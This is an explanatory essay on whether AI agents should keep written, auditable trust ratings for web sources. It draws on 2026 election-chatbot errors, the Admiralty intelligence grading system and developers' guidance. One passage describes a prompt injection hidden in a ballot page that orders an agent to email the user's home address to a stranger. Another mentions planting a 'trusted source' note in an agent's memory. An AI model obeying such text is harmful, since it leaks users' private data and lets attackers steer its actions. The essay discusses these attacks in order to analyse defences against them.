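# Should AI agents keep explicit, auditable trust ratings for the sources they use?

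## What it means for an agent to trust a source

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps towards a goal by searching, reading and calling software tools. Much of its information comes from outside sources such as websites, authors, document stores, tools and other agents. Some of these sources are wrong, out of date or dishonest, so the agent has to give each one some weight. Usually that weight is implicit, meaning it affects the answer but nobody records it. The alternative is a trust rating, which is a stored, readable estimate of how reliable a source is, together with the evidence for it. Whether agents should keep such ratings, in a form that people can inspect and correct, became a more concrete question in the weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026.

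### The Ballot Brief

On October 30, 2026, the Washington Post reported on The Ballot Brief, a website run by one person that had become a key source for chatbots answering questions about the elections. Ten days later, Gina Chua of the Tow-Knight Center, a journalism centre, wrote in *Where Truth Lies* that the site had no malicious purpose (Chua, 2026). Its pages carried citations and their layout happened to suit language models, which in her view had responded to structure rather than reliability. The Post found several errors on the site that also appeared in chatbot answers. After the newspaper raised the matter, ChatGPT cited the site far less often. Once the story ran, Microsoft's Copilot also cited it less, while Anthropic's system cited it more.

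A separate Post test of 3,000 AI-written voter guides gives an idea of what such errors look like. ChatGPT gave a Missouri resident a Senate race that was not taking place, and a guide for a Wyoming resident listed municipal candidates as running for federal seats. As Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports, the false information usually traced back to AI-generated websites. Chatbots also failed to name the congressional district for an exact address 48% of the time, and named the wrong one in 22% of the remaining cases. (The 48% is a rate of failing to answer, though the article's subtitle presents it as an error rate.)

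The citation counts for The Ballot Brief changed, but the reason isn't clear from the counts alone. OpenAI may have blocked the site, its search engine may have ranked the site lower, or the model may have begun to weigh it differently. Much larger shifts are just as hard to explain from outside. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports 1.57 million citations in 151,872 chatbot answers about 63 close races. Over the whole period, slightly more citations went to social media than to campaign websites. In October, the chatbots cited social media far less and cited campaign sites about two and a half times as often.

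The mix of cited sources also reveals little about the quality of an answer. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue, put 400 election questions to each of six models in June and found no clear correlation between citation habits and accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 89% and 84% of ordinary voter questions in English accurately and completely, though they cited very different sources. Answers from Meta's Muse Spark that cited social media were inaccurate about as often as its other answers. The researchers ran each question only once, so the gaps between models are rough estimates.

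### One question, from search to answer

Suppose a voter in the fictional Marlow County asks an agent to find the last day to request a mail ballot and add a reminder to her calendar. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) traced how real systems handle most of a request like this. They studied 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, then gave the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company.

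When an agent decides whether to search, it is in effect deciding how far to trust its own memory. On identical prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched 140 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched 825 times. Developers' instructions account for part of such differences. With the instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, OpenAI's o4-mini searched 478 times instead of 634, still more than three times as often as GPT-5.3-chat. More searching did not reliably produce better answers. On the prompts where GPT-5.3-chat chose to search, its factuality score (out of five) was 3.50 with search and 2.81 without. Claude's was 3.29 with search and 3.41 without.

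Once the agent searches, a search engine then selects the sources that the model can read. ChatGPT's engine returned about 43 links per request and DeepSeek's about 14. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received but were absent from Claude's. The voter in Marlow County will probably never learn that her choice of chatbot also determined whether Reddit was among the sources for her ballot deadline.

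The model then chooses among the links. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) documents that agents favour some items because of where they come from. Amani and colleagues found that the sites cited by the agents they studied generally rank higher in Tranco, a popularity ranking of websites, than the search results as a whole. They treat a high rank as a sign of authority. For this voter, rank is a poor sign of authority, because the county election office, which sets out the actual deadline, would probably rank far below any national news site.

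Next, the agent reads the sources. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents when a question is asked and adds their text to the model's input. The model answers from that text and from what it learned in training. If one page gives October 27 as the deadline and another gives October 31, the model resolves the conflict while writing its answer. Pages read early can also influence the rest of the search, because agents use terms from them in later queries.

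Readers see only part of this. In answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite. At least another 15% or so matched no page, and these claims scored lowest for factuality. The test shows that an uncited page contained the claim, but doesn't prove that the model took it from there. Even so, The Ballot Brief may have kept its influence on ChatGPT's answers despite the drop in citations.

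To set the reminder, the agent calls a tool, meaning an outside program it can operate, which here is the calendar. It enters the date it settled on and accepts the calendar's confirmation as true. Now suppose someone has hidden an order in one of the ballot pages telling any visiting AI agent to email the user's home address to a stranger. This is a prompt injection, which is text that someone puts in outside content for the agent to obey as an instruction. An agent that complies is trusting the page to direct its actions, which is a different kind of trust from believing the ballot deadline the page gives.

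An overseer is a person or automated checker who reviews what an agent did and can correct it. A good log would show the overseer the queries, the links and the calendar entry. It would not ordinarily show how much weight the agent gave each page or why the agent chose October 27.

### Reliability, credibility and permission

In this example, "trust" has meant three things. Source reliability is how often a source's claims in a given field turn out to be true. Claim credibility is how likely a particular claim is to be true, given all the evidence. Permission is what a source's content is allowed to make the agent do.

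A dependable county website can list an outdated deadline, and The Ballot Brief could be right about many races. For this reason, intelligence services grade the source and the report separately. Researchers who study language models also have to separate the two. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tests models on conflicting but equally plausible facts, so that a model's preference between them reflects the source and not the message.

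A piece of formal logic makes the step from source to claim easier to see. Aldini, Ciabattoni and colleagues (2024), in *Support + Belief = Decision Trust*, start from the idea that to trust a statement is to accept it as true although it might be false. They write T_φ(ψ) for trusting ψ on the strength of φ, and define it as

T_φ(ψ) := B(φ) ∧ B(φ ⇝ ψ)

Here B stands for belief, and φ ⇝ ψ means that ψ holds in the most likely situations where φ holds. Let φ be "the county site has almost always been right about deadlines" and ψ be "the deadline is October 27". The agent trusts the date if it believes the site has this record, Bφ, and believes that such a record makes the date likely, B(φ ⇝ ψ). Suppose the agent then learns ξ, that the page dates from 2022. In this logic φ ⇝ ψ does not guarantee (φ ∧ ξ) ⇝ ψ, so the agent may no longer have reason to believe the date, even though the site is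 as reliable as before. A trust rating supplies φ, but the agent must still judge whether φ supports the claim given what else it knows.

Believing a source is different from giving it permission to direct the agent's actions. *Local and Global Trust Based on the Concept of Promises* (2009) contrasts reliability, which can be observed and measured, with the trust involved in letting a user into a computer system without fear of theft. *MITRA* (2012), a general model of trust systems, separates beliefs about others from the decision to act on them, in which trust is one criterion among several. The agent may be right to believe the county website almost completely about deadlines while giving it no power to make the agent send email. The voter may misremember the date of the election, but she still has the right to tell the agent what to put in her calendar.

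### What a rating could contain

A written rating for an invented site, Marlow Votes, might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | The site's domain, plus the name of its only editor, which a reviewer confirmed |
| Field | Voting dates and procedures in Marlow County; no rating for candidates or polls |
| Score | 0.90, the share of checked claims that were true |
| Number of checks | 40 claims, of which 36 were true |
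| Evidence | Each claim, a saved copy of the page, and the county notice that confirms or refutes it |
| Date | Last check on October 12, 2026; due again after any change in election law |
| Who may change it | Two named reviewers; the agent may propose a change but not make one |

A score is more precise when it is based on more checks. A site with nine true claims out of ten and a site with 36 out of 40 both score 0.90, but a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) for the true rate runs from about 60% to 98% for the first site and from about 77% to 96% for the second. Both ranges are valid only if the reviewers drew the claims at random. Reviewers who look up only the claims that seem odd to them will get a different score.

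A trust record needs to state which subject it covers, since a newspaper can be reliable on county politics but unreliable on medicine. It also needs limits on who can change it, because anyone who can write to it can promote their own site, for example by planting a "trusted source" note in the agent's memory.

Existing proposals differ in how they fill in the record. The University of Oxford's *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents for Information Veracity*, a project that ran from February 2025 to February 2026, planned a map of web domains and the links between them. Each domain would have a credibility value, which the system would update based on the accuracy of the domain's evidence and its position among the links. The starting values would come from several nonpartisan organisations' ratings of popular news sites. Chua would have an agent follow a fact-checker's routine and check when the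 site began, how many people work there and with what credentials, who links to it, and how it handles corrections.

These ingredients measure two different things. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025), a survey, defines trustworthiness as an objective quality of the thing one trusts, and reputation as the collective perception of that quality. Checked claims are direct evidence of trustworthiness, while links and outside ratings reflect reputation, which is much easier to measure but can be badly wrong. Aldini and colleagues cite The Shed at Dulwich, which reached the top of Tripadvisor's London restaurant list in 2017 while serving fake food.

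### Explicit is not the same as auditable

A rating is explicit if it is stored where people can read it, and auditable if a second person can trace the score to its evidence, repeat the check, and determine whether the answer should have relied on the source. Many ratings would be explicit but not auditable.

*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) includes examples in which a Llama model rated websites and gave its reasons. The ratings and reasons are explicit, but there is hardly anything in them to audit. The model rated Good Day Temple low because it "couldn't find any information" about the site. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades publishers, also rates it low, but the model's reason gives a reviewer nothing to look up because it describes the model's ignorance, not the site's conduct. The same reasoning would give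 any honest new site a low rating. The model rated the *Witney Gazette*, a local newspaper in Oxfordshire, medium because it appeared to be a local news website, while Media Bias/Fact Check rates it high.

Ordinary chatbot answers have a similar gap. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 answers from two collections of real conversations, the latest from October 2025. They found that 31.9% of the answers used wording that invoked research, reports, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The collections may have lost some links that users saw at the time, so the true gap is probably narrower, but a great many links would have to be missing to close it.

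Biswas and Lin also draw on an older distinction between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance, which is a behaviour. A stored rating records something like the attitude. An agent could keep a flawless file on Marlow Votes and still answer from whichever page came first, so an audit has to cover how the agent uses the file as well as the file itself. Researchers can also partly check implicit trust by swapping the names of sources, keeping the claims equally plausible, and counting how often the model's answer changes. This requires an experiment, whereas an auditor could simply read a good record.

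### Four positions

There are four common views on how agents should handle trust, and a developer could adopt several of them at once. Supporters of written ratings want the agent to keep a file listing the errors of a site like The Ballot Brief, and to consult it in a way an overseer can follow. Others would leave trust to the model's judgement, because they expect a capable model that can see the page, competing sources and the question to weigh a claim better than any stored score could. A third group wants the surrounding software to limit what a web page can make an agent do, however much the agent believes the page. A fourth would have agents use ratings from outside bodies such as NewsGuard, which already grades news sites.

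## The case for written ratings, and the intelligence grades behind it

Supporters of written ratings argue that when implicit trust goes wrong, there is nothing to repair. Language models do treat sources differently. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), for instance, documents built-in assumptions about the credibility of news brands in models that handle both images and text. But a reviewer can't look up such an assumption, check the evidence for it and change it.

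Suppose an agent gives too much weight to Marlow Votes, the invented election site from the sample rating. If the weight is implicit, an overseer who spots a wrong ballot deadline can correct that one answer. The next voter to ask will probably get the same wrong date, because a model does not ordinarily learn from a conversation once it ends. The developer could retrain the model, add an instruction or block the site, but these are blunt tools for one bad date. With a written rating, a reviewer adds the error to the file, and every later answer that draws on the file starts from the corrected score. (A mistake in the file spreads just as efficiently.)

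People can also challenge a written rating. A record on The Ballot Brief would list the errors that counted against the site, and its owner could respond to them. Written ratings would also make agents easier to compare. If one agent gives October 27 as the deadline and another gives October 31, their files would show whether they disagree about the sources or only about this claim.

All of this assumes that the agent's answers follow its file.

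### Checking the publisher or checking the claims

Two recent proposals describe how an agent or a service might produce such records. Chua begins with a remark she heard from a misinformation researcher, that the "attack surface" for propaganda has moved upstream. Propagandists used to need both a false story and a channel that people trusted. Now it may be enough to get an AI system to treat a website as a good source, because the system will then spread the story, often without a citation that would let anyone trace it.

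She doubts that lists of approved and banned sites can keep up as AI multiplies the number of sites. Lists also favour old brand names over newcomers, and somebody has to decide who goes on them. She asks whether the Guardian is better than Fox News, and whom to ask for the most authoritative source in Kathmandu.

Her alternative is to write down the procedure. A developer would give a model a fixed series of steps (she suggests 15, as an illustration) and have it report the result of each, instead of asking it whether a site is trustworthy. The model would check the site's history, staff, links and corrections policy, what others have written about the site, and whether its coverage has caused major controversies. Tracer, a system that Chua and her colleagues built at Reuters, is a precedent. It grouped tweets into events and ranked their credibility, partly by following how experts in a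 field responded to a claim. She sees the audit trail as the main advantage of a written procedure, because it lets people see why the system reached a decision and whether they agree. She expects the procedure to produce mistakes and propagandists to game it.

The trail is the stronger half of this proposal. The steps reward age, staff size and incoming links, so they would favour established publishers in much the same way as an approved list. They would probably have flagged The Ballot Brief as a one-person operation, but they would also mark down Marlow Votes, which has a single careful editor, for the same reason. With the trail, that editor could at least see that staff size was the problem. None of the steps Chua names checks a sample of the site's claims for accuracy.

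Sampling claims is the core of "reliability tracking", one of five technologies in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025). Forethought is a research group concerned with the transition to advanced AI. Its tracker would rate public figures and organisations for people browsing the web, though an agent could use the same records. The system would collect someone's past public statements and sort a sample of them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model would then check the factual claims against primary sources, the predictions against what happened, and the promises against what the person did. Each type of claim would get its own score, so a politician could score well on facts and badly on promises. Users could inspect the method behind each score.

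Forethought estimates that assessing one track record might cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, depending on how many claims the system checks and how thoroughly. Few users would pay hundreds of dollars to check one source for one question. The economic argument for writing the judgement down is that many users could then share the cost.

The harder problems are about what to count. For vague claims, the sketch suggests averaging over the plausible interpretations. For controversial subjects, it suggests labelling them as controversial or letting users choose which sources to treat as true. The second option would give two users different ratings of the same person, which undermines the purpose of a shared record. A tracker could also reward people for making only boring claims, or for deleting statements that turned out to be wrong. Marlow Votes earned its 90% on dates that anyone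 can look up, and a site that attempted harder questions might be more useful but score lower. Forethought would add separate measures of who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones.

Forethought thinks an auditable method is probably essential for people to trust the tool, because unreliable sources would have an incentive to discredit it. A companion sketch, "provenance tracing", would attach to each claim its chain of citations, with a reliability score for every link. It would check for circular citations and treat unsourced AI output as weak evidence. Forethought warns that a model's errors could accumulate along such a chain.

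Early prototypes of reliability tracking exist, but they are proposals, and nobody yet knows how such ratings perform over years of daily use. Military intelligence, however, has used written ratings for about eighty years, and researchers have studied how well they work.

### The Admiralty system

During the Second World War, the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division began to grade reports with a letter for the source and a number for the information. Ewen Montagu, who served in the division, credited the idea to its director, John Godfrey. NATO later adopted the system, and members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance use it as well. The wording varies a little between manuals, but the grades are roughly these:

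| Source | Grounds for the grade | Information | Grounds for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | No doubt about authenticity, trustworthiness or competence; a history of complete reliability | 1: confirmed | Independent sources confirm it; logical and consistent with other information |
| B: usually reliable | Minor doubts; mostly valid information in the past | 2: probably true | Unconfirmed, but logical and consistent with other information |
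| C: fairly reliable | Some doubt; has provided valid information before | 3: possibly true | Unconfirmed, reasonably logical, agrees with some other information |
| D: not usually reliable | Significant doubt; has provided valid information before | 4: doubtful | Unconfirmed, possible but not logical, no other information on the subject |
| E: unreliable | Lacks authenticity, trustworthiness and competence; a history of invalid information | 5: improbable | Unconfirmed, not logical, contradicted by other information |
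| F: cannot be judged | No basis for a judgement | 6: cannot be judged | No basis for a judgement |

*A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) explains that an officer gives a source an F when it is new to her or has not supplied relevant information before. F is therefore not the worst grade, even though it comes last. The Llama model rated the website Good Day Temple low because it could find nothing about the site. Under this system, it would have given the site an F.

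Each letter combines a source's honesty and competence, which a user might want to know separately. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* treats the letters mainly as a measure of trust in the source's honesty, but the official descriptions also include competence. An honest amateur and a skilled liar could both receive a D, though the amateur will probably make mistakes on difficult subjects and the liar will mislead wherever there is something to gain.

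The central rule is that the grader judges the source and the information separately. Suppose Marlow Votes, a site with 36 true claims out of 40, announces that voters can request mail ballots until November 2. The county's notice gives October 27, and nothing else mentions a change. The grader gives the site a B because it is usually right, and the announcement a 5 because it contradicts the best information available. The combined grade is B5, meaning an improbable report from a usually reliable source.

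An agent that stored only one blended score would lose the distinction between the site's reliability and the report's credibility. A B5 rating is a reason to contact the county, since a usually reliable site may have heard about a change early, while E5 would be a reason not to bother. If the county then announces that a court has extended the deadline, the report moves from 5 to 1 and the site stays at B. If the report turns out to be false, the site's record becomes 36 out of 41, or 88%, and it probably keeps its B.

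The rule also guards against counting a source's reputation twice. Suppose a grader thinks the November 2 date is improbable but raises it to "doubtful" because Marlow Votes is usually right. A reader then sees B4 and raises the odds again because of the B.

The two grades should correlate even when officers judge them separately, because good sources send more true reports than bad ones. Honest graders will therefore produce many A1s and few A5s. Most of the evidence that officers fail to keep the scales apart is that the grades correlate, which would happen to some extent even if officers did keep them apart.

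### What officers do with the grades

In 1968, Baker, McKendry and Mace published a study of US Army "spot reports", the short messages that units send in from the field. It covered all the messages that two divisions filed during seven days of an exercise. Samet (1975) recounts in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* that fewer than half of the spot reports had ratings. In 87% of the ratings, the letter and the number held the same place on their scales (A1, B2, C3 and so on). B2 alone made up 74%.

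Some of this matching is reasonable, for the reason just given. The high share of B2s is harder to justify, because a grade that three in four reports receive is little help in choosing between them. Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study intelligence methods, suggested in 2019 that B2 is a comfortable choice for graders who will have to answer for their ratings, because it marks a report as valuable without making the grader look overconfident or uncritical.

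The army's forms may have made things worse. Ringel, Baker and colleagues (1969), in *Human Factors Research in Command Information Processing Systems*, note that officers who had to write a report on plain paper left the ratings out. The army's new computer system rejected any message that lacked them, so busy officers probably entered ratings without much thought.

In a follow-up study, Baker and Mace compared the grades given by officers on an intelligence course with the answers their school considered correct. According to Samet, the officers differed from the school on about 15% of source grades, which rate who is speaking, and 49% of information grades, which rate whether a particular report is true.

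In his own experiment on how people interpret the grades, Samet gave army captains who were finishing an intelligence course a set of written tasks and repeated most of them two weeks later. Of the 49 who attended both sessions, he excluded 12 for incoherent answers, leaving 37. In one task, the captains saw a report's source grade and estimated how likely the report was to have each information grade, and then did the reverse. Ten treated the two scales as unrelated, as the field manual intended, while the other 27 expected the grades to match. Samet thought the majority's approach was better, because an officer who knows only who sent a report can best estimate its truth from the sender's record. When he asked directly, 24 of the 37 said they could not truly make the two judgements independently.

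In another task, each captain compared 100 pairs of reports, with one report predicting an attack on camp X and the other an attack on camp Y. In each pair, one report had the better source grade and the other had the better information grade, as with A3 and C1. The captains went with the report that had the better information grade 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second.

The captains also estimated how likely reports with different grades were to be true. On average, they gave 73% to a report from a B source with no information grade, 21% to a report graded 5 with no source grade, and 31% to a B5 report, the combination in the Marlow example. Dropping two grades on the source scale lowered their estimates about as much as dropping one grade on the information scale.

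The captains largely agreed on the order of the grades, with a mean rank correlation of 0.89 between pairs, but the averages hide wide differences in the probabilities they assigned. Readings of both "fairly reliable" and "possibly true" ranged from 40% to 80%, and "completely reliable" meant 65% to one captain and 99% to another. Two commanders could therefore receive the same C3 report and make opposite decisions without either misreading it.

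Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) report a further problem in Samet's data. In about a third of cases, comparing the captains' choices between reports with the probabilities the same captains assigned gave a tie or a contradiction. They then ran two experiments, one with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and one with 175 members of the public. Participants saw information with various combinations of grades and rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy it was, and how likely they would be to use it.

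The new results only partly agree with the old ones. Samet's captains thought a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1) was about twice as likely to be true as an improbable report from a completely reliable one (A5). The analysts also rated E1 as more accurate, but only slightly, and their ratings showed no clear difference for less extreme pairs such as A3 and C1. When asked how trustworthy the information was, the analysts favoured the report with the better source grade in all three comparisons. Replacing "accurate" with "trustworthy" changed which grade mattered more, though both questions were about the information.

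Researchers also disagree about whether mismatched grades make people less consistent. In 2023, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues found that analysts answered more consistently on a repeat test when the two grades matched. Kelly and colleagues used a different measure of error and found that the analysts' answers were least consistent for matching grades. They suspect that the earlier result came from that study's scoring rule, which penalised pairs of answers near the middle of the scale. Basing the design of a rating system on either finding would be unwise.

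### Attempts to repair the system

Ringel and colleagues describe the most obvious fix, giving officers clearer steps. Researchers made two flow charts of yes-or-no questions that led to a grade. One followed the field manual and the other included suggestions from instructors at an intelligence school. Officers who used the charts were neither faster nor more accurate than those who did not. The researchers concluded that intelligence staff did not have time for the rating scheme, even with the decisions laid out for them.

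This result should worry supporters of Chua's fifteen steps a little. Lack of time is not much of a problem for a machine, but the charts didn't improve accuracy either. However, the officers' charts covered both the source grade and the information grade, and officers had made mistakes more often on the information grade. Chua's steps mostly concern the publisher, and many involve facts that someone can look up, such as when a site began.

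Samet wanted a more radical change, in which each report would carry a single number, the probability that it is true, based on everything known about it, including its source. The army would still keep a record of each source's reliability and revise it as evidence came in, perhaps with separate ratings for different kinds of information. An officer who knew nothing else about a report could use the source's latest rating. These source ratings are close to the trust ratings that supporters now want agents to keep. Of the 37 captains, 21 favoured a single scale.

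A probability avoids confusion over what "fairly reliable" means, but it can still be wrong. Samet expected it to be very hard to get graders to assign accurate probabilities, so that 70% of reports rated at 70% turn out to be true. He could cite only preliminary work, including a trial with reports on aerial photographs, and he called for extensive testing of any new scale before the army adopted it. NATO's 2016 doctrine still has the letter and number grades.

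Researchers have built vocabularies for probability from evidence of how readers interpret the words. In tests on climate science and intelligence analysis, people understood these vocabularies better than the official ones of the US National Intelligence Council and UK Defence Intelligence. The finding concerns words for likelihood in finished reports, but the same method could help to define source grades.

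Listing the criteria has had mixed success. In one test, 15 people used a rubric based on official US standards to score the reasoning in 64 intelligence reports. Individual raters agreed poorly despite training, but scores averaged across groups of raters had good to excellent reliability. This suggests that a rating of Marlow Votes based on a detailed checklist may be less reliable with one reviewer than with several.

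### Language models as graders

No published study appears to have tested language models on the Admiralty grades. There has been little testing in open-source intelligence (intelligence work using publicly available material) generally. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review, found more than twenty papers citing hallucination (a model producing false statements) as the main reliability concern, but only one measured rate, which was 4% under favourable conditions.

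Some systems from 2026 use written source grades to evaluate AI answers. *JADE* (2026), a method for judging AI work on professional tasks, sorts sources into four tiers with fixed weights. Official platforms, government sites and university sites get 1.00, major research firms and global news media get 0.75, technology media and developer communities get 0.50, and unknown domains and small blogs get 0.25. The rule is easy to read and criticise. Its top-tier examples include tiktok.com, which makes sense for TikTok's own documentation but not for users' uploads. Marlow Votes would get 0.25 regardless of its record.

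*JADE* also gives a letter grade to the sourcing as a whole, and one reason for a failing F is that every source is unknown. In the Admiralty system, an F means that nobody can judge the source yet. A developer who mixed up the two conventions would treat every new website as a bad source.

*Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in AI search, scores types of source separately for each topic and gives a reason for every score. For programming questions, developer communities such as Stack Overflow get 5, official documentation gets 4 because it may lag behind practice, and individual blogs get 2. For education, ministries and peer-reviewed research get 5 and journalism gets 3. A reader who thinks official documentation deserves a 5 can see which reason to dispute. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) has a model sort each citation into one of six types, such as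 primary, scholarly or commercial, and flag outlets under state control. The flag applies to Russia's RT but not to the BBC, which is editorially independent despite receiving public money. A formula from an expert panel then combines the results into a score from 0 to 100 for the whole answer.

All three systems grade a source by its type. An Admiralty letter is supposed to reflect the individual source's record, which takes more work to establish but lets a good small site earn a good grade.

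Results are mixed when models judge credibility themselves. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (2026) compared three models' ratings of 47 American and German news outlets with experts' ratings and found consistently high agreement. In *On the Viability of Exploiting Large Language Models for Misinformation Annotation*, however, models and humans showed almost no agreement on the credibility of search results. One possible explanation is that models share a pattern Baker and Mace found among officers, who did far better on sources than on individual reports. Another is that the models' training data included expert ratings of well-known outlets, which would help very little with an obscure county site.

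There is also little evidence so far that recorded grades work better than a model's own sense of its confidence. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) borrows from the Islamic practice of assessing a saying of the Prophet by examining the chain of people who passed it on, and applies it to systems in which several AI agents pass claims to each other. It compares its grades with a system that relies on stated confidence. But these confidence scores came from surface features of each claim's text and a random-looking number, and had almost no correlation (0.04) with whether the claim was corrupted. The paper acknowledges this and leaves open whether a real model's confidence would have done better.

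### What agents could take from the system

Agents mostly don't run out of time as the army's officers did, so an agent can go through every step for every site, save a copy of each page and record who or what made each judgement. It can also keep the grading of the source separate from the grading of the claim, which the captains found so difficult. A developer could have one run of the model grade the source without seeing the new claim, and another grade the claim with the source's name removed, whereas an officer who has seen the name can't forget it. The separation would not be perfect, because a model may recognise a site from its style or from details in the text. But an overseer could test for this by changing the name and repeating the grading, which is much easier with software than with people.

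Averaging over several graders is easy for software too, though the benefit may be smaller because runs of the same model are likely to share many of their mistakes, even if there are fifteen of them, while fifteen people make partly different ones. Using models from different companies might help, and so would having a person check a sample.

Other parts of the system transfer badly to the web. A grade of 1 requires confirmation from independent sources, and Samet asked in 1975 what to do when several sources confirm each other by repeating the same highly improbable item. Online, ten sites that copied an error from The Ballot Brief would look like ten confirmations. The agent would have to trace where each site got its information, as in Forethought's provenance sketch, before it could give any item a 1.

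A source grade also depends on someone later finding out whether the source was right. For a ballot deadline, the agent can check with the county. Many other claims never get an authoritative answer, and an agent might be tempted to count agreement with other websites instead, which would measure how conventional a site is. The compulsory box is a danger here too. If the software requires a score for every site, the agent will supply one, and a log full of confident-looking 0.8s would be no more useful than one full of B2s. The agent needs an equivalent of the F grade and should not be penalised for using it.

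Even a well-kept source file may matter less than its supporters hope. Samet asked the captains which grade they would want if they could have only one, and nearly all chose the grade for the information. An agent that can read the county's notice has little need for Marlow Votes' record. The record is most useful when the agent finds a claim it can't check any other way.

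## The case for leaving trust to the model's judgement

People who would leave trust to the model think that most questions are like looking up a ballot deadline, which an agent can do from the county's own notice. The model can also consider a page's date, its citations and what the user means to do with the answer, while a stored score predates the question.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the general view behind this position in *Claude's Constitution*, the document that Anthropic uses to train its model, Claude. They generally prefer to guide a model by giving it good values and the judgement to apply them to each case, rather than clear rules and decision procedures. They argue that an employer trusts an experienced professional to work without a rigid checklist, and that rules often fail in situations nobody foresaw.

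They also worry about what a model learns from a narrow rule. If Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when it didn't help, Claude might generalise and put avoiding blame ahead of people's needs. Similarly, a model trained never to cite a site rated below 0.8 might learn to pick sources that nobody could blame it for using, much as army officers seem to have chosen the rating B2 because it was safe.

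Askell and colleagues write about behaviour in general, and their argument allows an agent to treat a trust rating as one piece of evidence among several. The disagreement with supporters of written ratings is over what should happen when the model's judgement conflicts with the rating.

### What the developers ask for

Under Anthropic's brief guidance on outside content, Claude should "always use good judgment" when evaluating search results, documents, tool results and the output of subagents (copies of Claude that work on part of a task for another copy). It might reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and it should show "appropriate skepticism" towards low-quality or unreliable websites. The guidance doesn't define an unreliable website or specify how much skepticism is appropriate.

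Anthropic relies on Claude's judgement for what to believe, but sets a firm rule for instructions in outside content. Claude must treat them as information, not as commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, for example, Claude should note that they are there and then act on what the user wants.

OpenAI's Model Spec, last revised on October 29, 2026, describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the aim as good judgement in situations that instructions don't address, combined with faithfulness to human intent and oversight. The core of the Spec is the "chain of command", which gives each instruction a level of authority so that the model can resolve conflicts between OpenAI, developers and users (OpenAI, *Our approach to the Model Spec*). In the first version, from 2024, OpenAI told models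 to assume that quoted text, attachments and tool outputs contain untrusted data, and to treat instructions in them as information (quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October text with the previous one and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". The Spec now lists manipulation by third parties among the main sources of risk.

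"Untrusted" in the 2024 text concerns permission, so a calendar's output can be untrusted and still be right about the date. The October revision also has a new subsection called "consider context carefully". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. That would help an agent understand the voter, but not decide between two websites.

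The two companies rely on judgement to different degrees. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as principles and rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character, and thinks the revision may have widened the gap. Under a new section of the revised Spec, models should also support oversight and make their actions legible. An agent could do this partly by noting why it preferred one page to another, which is a small step towards a written rating.

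### One journal, two subjects

A single trust score can mislead because a source's reliability depends on the subject. Suppose reviewers score a medical journal by checking 100 of its claims, most about drug trials and the rest about software that interprets images such as X-rays. The score would mostly reflect how reliable the journal is on drug trials, even when an agent uses it to judge a claim about the software.

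| Subject | Claims checked | True claims | Share true | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | 80 | 76 | 95% | 88% to 98% |
| Computer vision | 20 | 11 | 55% | 34% to 74% |
| Both together | 100 | 87 | 87% | 79% to 92% |

The journal's referees know how to assess a drug trial, but few would notice that a team had tested its software on the images used to train it. An agent that stored only the combined 87% would trust the drug claims slightly too little and the software claims far too much. It couldn't detect this from the interval, which excludes both the 95% rate for drug claims and the 55% rate for software claims. The score also depends on what the reviewers happened to check. If they had checked 50 claims on each subject and found the same rates, the same journal would have scored 75%.

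Supporters of written ratings would reply that a rating should cover one field, as the record for Marlow Votes does. That works for this journal, though it would need two ratings instead of one. But each rating could be divided further, because the journal may be better on whether a drug works than on its rare side effects, and better in its research articles than in its editorials. Chua treats one section of a newspaper as a separate source when asking whether to trust the Wall Street Journal's opinion page more than that of the New York Times.

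Rating each source separately for ten fields and three kinds of article takes 30 ratings per source, or 150,000 for 5,000 sources. At 40 checks per rating, that is six million checks, compared with 200,000 for one score per source. If each rating cost what Forethought estimates for one track record, the full set would cost from several thousand dollars to tens of millions. A large AI company could probably afford much of that range. But some ratings might still have too few claims to check, because a medical journal may publish only a handful of papers on computer vision in a year.

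A developer could work around the shortage by using the journal's rating in another field as the starting point for a new one, then updating it as claims are checked. Suppose the 95% for drug trials counts as much as ten checks. After four claims about computer vision, two of them true, the estimate is (2 + 9.5) / (4 + 10), or 82%. After all twenty, it is (11 + 9.5) / (20 + 10), or 68%, still well above the 55% that the reviewers found. This method saves work if the two fields are alike, but otherwise the starting rating is misleading.

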